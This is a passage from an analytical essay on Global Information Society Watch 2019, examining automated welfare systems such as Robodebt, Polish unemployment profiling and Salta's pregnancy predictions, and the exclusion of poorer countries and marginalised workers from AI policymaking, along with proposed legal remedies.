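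In Salta itself, a new provincial government ended the predictions after the 2019 elections, according to Balmaceda and two colleagues. In their academic article, however, they say only that the official claims seem to have stopped since the change of government. The system probably did end then, but there is little evidence.

### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide what help an unemployed person could get. Jędrzej Niklas explains the procedure in the edition's Poland chapter. A staff member interviewed the person at a computer, and the software scored each answer and each piece of demographic data from 0 to 8. The total determined which of three profiles the person was placed in, according to how far they seemed to be from finding work. People in the third profile, the furthest from a job, could apply for very little help.

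The government wanted to cut costs, work more efficiently and tailor help to the individual. These aims are reasonable, since a job centre with a limited training budget has to ration it. But the score estimated how hard it would be for someone to find work, not whether training would help. A person with poor prospects might gain more from a course than someone who would soon have found a job anyway.

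Unemployed people did not know which facts counted, which answers the staff had entered for them or how the software calculated the result. Critics said it discriminated against single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents. In an official evaluation, 44% of the staff said the profiling was useless in their everyday work. Some staff treated the result as final, while others adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted, so the amount of automation depended on which official the person saw.

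The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against the system and persuaded the national human rights commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled against the system because a minister had set the rules on what personal data to collect, when the constitution required parliament to do so by statute. The government abandoned the system the following year. The court did not decide whether the scores were discriminatory, so a government could in principle have brought profiling back by having parliament pass those rules into law.

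### Errors, appeals and the role of AI

Robodebt's errors were the easiest of the three to prove, because a worker with old payslips could show that a debt was false. In Salta, officials would have had to wait years to find out whether a prediction was right, and any help they gave in the meantime could have changed the outcome. An unemployed Pole could not show what would have happened with a different profile. This difference in proof may partly explain why only the Australians received compensation on any scale.

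None of the systems gave people a good way to object. Australians had a right of review but struggled to reach anyone or learn how the department had calculated the debt. Girls in Salta probably did not know they were on a list. Poland's health service has a better arrangement for e-WUŚ, a system that checks whether patients have insurance. It made thousands of mistakes after its introduction in 2013, so the government let patients sign a statement disputing the result, see the doctor anyway and send proof within two weeks. Robodebt, by contrast, demanded the money unless the person could produce proof. Niklas writes that the Polish arrangement works well in most cases, though it can fail migrants and homeless people who lack an identity number or documents.

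Expert criticism alone did not stop any of the three systems. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the Senate inquiry, and Salta kept its system after the laboratory had detailed the flaws in its method. Courts ended the Australian and Polish systems, while the survival of Salta's seems to have depended on who won an election.

Only Salta used machine learning. Its model was a "boosted decision tree", a series of simple decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Poland's software added up scores, and Robodebt's faulty step was a division that anyone could do on paper. The harm is best documented in these last two cases, which are good evidence of what happens when a government automates a decision, applies it to huge numbers of people and makes them prove it wrong, but are therefore poor evidence about the particular dangers of AI.

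The choice of remedy depends on this distinction. Publishing the formula would have been enough to expose Robodebt, because the error was visible in it. With a learned model, outsiders also need to know what data the developers used and how they tested it. The laboratory found the SMOTE error only because an employee had posted the method online. A law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to Robodebt.

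### Alston's report and newer systems

Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reached similar conclusions in a report to the General Assembly in October 2019, a month before the edition came out. He wrote that governments were using digital technology in welfare to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish", a phrase Peña and Varon later took up. He warned of a "digital welfare dystopia" and argued that such systems often accompanied benefit cuts and made individuals accountable to the state, rather than the other way around. Robodebt fits this description closely, with its savings targets and reversed burden of proof. Poland's profiling fits in part, since it gave the least help to those with the worst prospects. Salta fits less well, because officials there said they wanted to offer families more help, but it illustrates Alston's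 complaint that technology companies working in welfare face almost no human rights obligations.

Alston wanted governments to keep pursuing the technology, but to start by asking how it could raise the living standards of poor people and to stop concentrating on fraud and savings.

A later case comes from Jordan, a poorer country, where the Takaful programme, partly financed by the World Bank, pays cash to poor families. A 2023 Human Rights Watch investigation described how an algorithm ranked applicants using 57 indicators, including water and electricity use and car ownership. The investigators met families who needed an old car to fetch water, or whose electricity bills were high because their appliances were inefficient. Unlike in Robodebt, a family could lose out even when the calculation was correct, because the indicators were poor measures of hardship. The programme also paid people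 who needed the money, and a fair judgement would have to compare its mistakes with those of officials choosing by hand.

State use of AI in Latin America is at an early stage but accelerating rapidly, according to Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a collection of case studies. In 2026 Argentina's national government launched a different kind of system from the one in Salta. Digital Watch's *Argentina launches AI ‘Digital Twin’ system for social policy simulations* describes it as a model of society on which officials can test changes to subsidies and other policies before making them. The system does not pick out individuals, so it avoids the danger of labelling a particular girl. But if a bad simulation leads to a subsidy cut, the people who lose money will have no individual decision to appeal.

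## Who was left out of policymaking, and what the edition recommended

Global Information Society Watch 2019 describes exclusion at two levels. Poorer countries have little say over AI systems that foreign companies design and foreign governments regulate. Within a country, officials often plan AI systems without involving the people they will affect.

### Exclusion between countries

Marda's complaint that a few people build AI systems and impose them on others is partly about the divide between rich and poor countries. In her GISWatch introduction, she writes that the builders are mostly large American and, increasingly, Chinese companies, which often bring their systems to poorer countries as pilot projects or in the name of economic development. Experts and officials in rich countries write the safeguards, using evidence from those countries. Considerations from the global South enter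 the discussion afterwards, "if at all".

Marda supports the claim about evidence by inviting readers to check which countries the references in high-level AI documents come from. That would be a fair test, but she gives no count.

According to GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development* (2019), Zimbabwe gave a Chinese company its national identity database to train facial recognition software. This fits Marda's account well, since Zimbabweans supplied the data for a product that a foreign company would own. Rwanda fits less well. Finlay quotes the Rwanda chapter, which says companies came because it was a "proof-of-concept" country, where they could test prototypes before selling them elsewhere. Rwanda seems to have wanted this role, so it is hard to say that anyone imposed the technology on its government, though that doesn't tell us whether anyone asked the Rwandans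 who used the prototypes.

### Exclusion inside a country: Pune's smart toilets

In GISWatch's *Interrogating “smartness”* (2019), Prasad and Marda study Pune, a city of 6.4 million people whose own government chose the technology. In 2017, Pune announced that it would become the world's first "smart sanitation city", with technical help from the Toilet Board Coalition, a business-led partnership. The plan relied on sensors, and AI was only under consideration. The sensors would count visitors to public toilets, detect pathogens and measure the flow through treatment plants, and operators would use the data to decide when a toilet needed cleaning.

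Most sanitation workers are women from Dalit communities, whom upper castes regard as impure and who have long had little access to other work. The city hires them through contractors, so labour law often does not protect them. Prasad and Marda worried that data on the state of the toilets would let private operators watch the cleaners around the clock. They also objected that nobody was collecting data that might help the workers, such as their workload or need for protective equipment.

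The evidence, which comes from public documents and some interviews, supports the complaint about planning fairly well, because the documents describe what toilet users, businesses and city managers would gain but leave out the people who clean. The evidence on who took part is weaker. At least two of the city's consultation meetings were held in housing societies, among people who could afford to own or rent homes there, and Prasad and Marda found no sign that sanitation workers attended. But they wrote that the make-up of the meetings "remains to be studied". The claim about surveillance is a prediction.

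Other parts of the edition make stronger claims. Finlay writes that the project in effect allowed private companies to "discipline" the workers, and the thematic report on sustainable human development lists smart sanitation in India among the projects "shown to perpetuate systemic caste biases". Prasad and Marda showed that the planners had overlooked caste, but they did not measure how the toilets affected anyone's working life. Toilets that wash their own floors might well have spared cleaners some unpleasant work.

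### Why human rights are only a minimum

Marda calls human rights a "minimum requirement" for AI. They give officials and courts a list of things a system must not do, and an impact assessment can check the system against that list. Following the historian Samuel Moyn, she says this is not enough. Moyn argues that human rights aim to secure enough for everyone but don't address inequality above that level. Social justice adds questions about fairness, inclusion and who benefits. For instance, Pune's operators could respect every cleaner's privacy while the project still left cleaning as the only work open to most Dalit women in the trade.

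Jędrzej Niklas reaches a similar view from Poland in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). He thinks privacy and data protection law deal with narrow harms to individuals and often miss injustices to groups. He would add social rights, which cover access to particular services and participation in making the policies behind them.

However, "fairness" is much harder to enforce than a right. A court can decide whether a police force had legal authority to collect someone's data, but it would struggle to decide whether a sanitation policy does enough about caste, which is mostly a political question. That may be why most of the edition's concrete recommendations are about legal procedure.

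### Data protection law before deployment

Finlay calls adequate data protection law "an essential prerequisite" for introducing AI. The thematic report on sustainable human development applies this to digital identity schemes, recommending that "where possible" governments have the law in place before introducing them. The qualification matters because waiting years for a law would also delay identity documents for people who lack them. Almost 40% of people over 15 in low-income countries have no official identity document, and many need one to enrol a child in school or get a loan.

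In GISWatch's *AI in Africa* (2019), Raymond Onuoha of Research ICT Africa is more cautious than contributors who treat the GDPR as a template. By his figures, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had comprehensive data protection laws, and only three had ratified the Malabo Convention, the union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data, which came into force in 2023. A common regime for the continent could oblige governments to pay for regulators they cannot afford. One expert told Onuoha that a government still struggling to feed schoolchildren would not put data protection first.

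Onuoha still regards the GDPR as a model, though no "silver bullet", and particularly wants to copy the way it applies to foreign companies that handle local people's data. He therefore disagrees with the other authors more about cost and timing than about content. Data protection laws have since spread across Africa, but enforcement is patchy, which suggests that he was right to worry about cost.

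### Published assessments and human review

In her GISWatch chapter on Robodebt, Mann asks governments to assess a system's risks before they introduce it and periodically afterwards, to look specifically at vulnerable groups, and to publish the results. The Australian department refused to release its documents on Robodebt's risks. In June 2019 the information commissioner ordered it to release papers first requested in 2017, and the department appealed. When SHARE Foundation asked Serbia's interior ministry for an assessment, the ministry had none to publish.

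Prasad and Marda also want governments to be transparent when they buy private technology for public services. Anulekha Nandi of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, who wrote the other Indian chapter, wants governments to disclose their service agreements with AI companies so that outsiders can see who may use the data.

Mann also wants people to be able to reach a human when they challenge a decision, and cites Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's restriction on automated decisions, as one approach. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects or affect a person significantly. The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists exceptions for cases where the person consents, a contract makes the processing necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must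 have safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

A debt notice like those in Robodebt would probably fall under the article, since a demand for money has legal effects. But a government could use the third exception by passing a law with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" leaves another gap. An official sat at the computer in every Polish job centre, so the government could have argued that a person made the decision, even where staff just accepted the score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely heavily on it.

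Mann's other suggestion, a right to understand the basis of a decision, is at least as important as human review, because a reviewer who saw only Robodebt's averaged income would have repeated the mistake.

Article 22 has not become a universal standard. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that the article remains in force in the EU but the United Kingdom has replaced it with four new articles. Nandi complained in 2019 that India's draft data protection bill gave people no right to know about automated decisions or opt out of them, and the law India passed in 2023 has no equivalent either.

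### Liability for wrong decisions

Several authors found it unclear whether responsibility for an algorithm's wrong decision should lie with the developer, the company that runs the service or the public body that uses it. One solution, which Finlay takes from the Ukraine chapter, is to register algorithms as legal entities, much like companies. Estonia was debating a bill to do this.

Treating an algorithm as a legal entity would let victims sue it, but they might not be compensated. Unlike a company, an algorithm has no assets to pay them with unless the law makes its owner fund or insure it. The owner might also escape liability more easily than before by pointing to the algorithm as a separate legal entity. In the edition's best-documented case, finding someone to hold liable was hardly a problem, because the Australian government had issued the debts itself.

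### Trials that look for harm

Nandi proposes "risk sandboxing", which would test how a product's decisions affect vulnerable and marginalised people before its general release, using principles of non-discrimination as the standard. Regulatory and data sandboxes, by contrast, are meant to promote innovation. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under relaxed rules and official supervision. In a data sandbox, it gets controlled access to large sets of anonymised data.

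Her case is a Microsoft system that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used to predict which children would drop out of school. It began with about 50,000 pupils in just over 1,000 schools and grew to cover five million children. The pilot used data on tenth-year pupils, partly because their exam results were already online. But free school lunches, which keep many poor children in school, stop after the eighth year. Children who left then were missing from the data, so the model was trained on pupils who had stayed. A trial focused on the poorest children might have exposed this gap before the expansion.

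Nandi does not say who would run such trials or what would happen to the people in them. If the software's decisions take effect during the trial, marginalised people bear the risk first. Officials could avoid this by running the software alongside the existing procedure and comparing the results without acting on them.

### Whether to build a system at all

Mann wants governments to consult the public on whether to introduce a system and how to design it. Writing about Pune, Prasad and Marda ask critics to question whether a system should exist and who benefits from it, as well as whether it is accurate. Niklas goes furthest and sees room for campaigns that call for the "abolition of specific systems that cause harm". But he also writes that automation in welfare is necessary when social programmes are large.

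GISWatch's *An artificial intelligence revolution in public finance management in Tunisia* (2019) seems to point the other way, since its leading recommendation is for the government to help AI start-ups raise funds. But Tunisia's finance ministry was testing algorithms that sorted its own transactions and picked out unusual ones, because its auditors could not check them all and the public distrusted officials. A false alarm there would mean extra work for an auditor, whereas in Australia's Robodebt it meant a bill for someone on benefits. It would therefore be consistent to fund the Tunisian software and scrap the Australian system. The Tunisian chapter describes mostly plans and tests, though, so it gives little reason to expect that the software would reduce corruption.

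Consultation also takes expertise, as another of Niklas's examples shows. Poland used a statutory formula based on the 2011 census to distribute money for disabled people among local governments. Disability organisations argued that the census misrepresented the number of disabled people, so some areas received too little. They won changes to the formula in 2018, but they had to draft mathematical amendments to the law, which Pune's sanitation workers would need a lot of help to do.

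### Control over data

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, think most of these remedies miss the main problem. In their thematic report, *Radicalising the AI governance agenda*, they argue that debates about AI and human rights concentrate on bias and neglect the distribution of wealth. A few multinational companies hold the data from which AI learns, and each improvement in their products brings them more of it. Advice to poorer countries to train workers and encourage start-ups is of little use because the start-ups cannot get the data. Most of these countries also cannot inspect the companies' algorithms. They lack the market power that might let the EU do so, and the United States resists demands for inspection in trade talks.

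Gurumurthy and Chami want international law to recognise a country's sovereignty over its data as part of its right to development. Governments could then restrict transfers abroad and make companies share data of national importance. They also propose controls on foreign investment in start-ups and a binding treaty on the human rights duties of multinationals.

Onuoha objects that if African governments force companies to keep data within their borders, the companies may take their investment elsewhere. A large market like India can probably run that risk more safely than a small one. Sovereignty over data also gives governments power that some would use against their own citizens, as the chapters on surveillance show. Gurumurthy and Chami say the rules must balance the state's claims with those of individuals and communities, but that balance depends on regulators and courts that many of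 the countries lack.

### Who should make the rules

Onuoha recommends a "multistakeholder" process, in which governments, companies, universities and civil society work out policy together. In GISWatch's *Algorithms and social media* (2019), Joy Liddicoat questions how well this works. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Within a day, platforms had removed 1.5 million copies of the video. New Zealand and France then led the Christchurch Call, in which technology companies made voluntary promises, including one to review how their algorithms steer people towards extremist material.

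Liddicoat's doubts are narrower than Finlay suggests when he says she asks whether the approach to policy design is failing. She accepts that engineers and others have cooperated successfully on the internet's technical standards, but asks whether the same method can work for social media and whether regulation is now the only realistic option. One critic she cites says social media companies have failed to enforce even their own rules. She still wants civil society to have an equal role with government and business. Her position is compatible with Onuoha's if everyone helps to write the rules and the state then enforces them.

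### International measures since 2019

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The nonbinding recommendation calls for impact assessments and rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Parts of it resemble the edition's proposals, but UNESCO's work was under way before the edition appeared, since Marda's introduction lists UNESCO's ethics commission among the bodies studying the subject.

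In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and has its first meeting set for Geneva in July 2026. No more than two panel members may share a nationality, which partly addresses Marda's complaint about who takes part. The panel does less to address her complaint about evidence, because its task is to assess existing research, and it will have little to assess on poorer countries if few people have studied AI there.

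India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, after earlier ones in Britain, South Korea and France.

Marda had no count of the countries left out, but the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published one in 2024. It looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them. Only seven countries belonged to all seven, but one of the initiatives came from the G7, so no country outside that group could have belonged to them all. The figure of 118 is better evidence for Marda's argument about countries. It doesn't measure exclusion within them. India had joined several of the initiatives, but its membership gave Pune's sanitation workers no say over the toilets.
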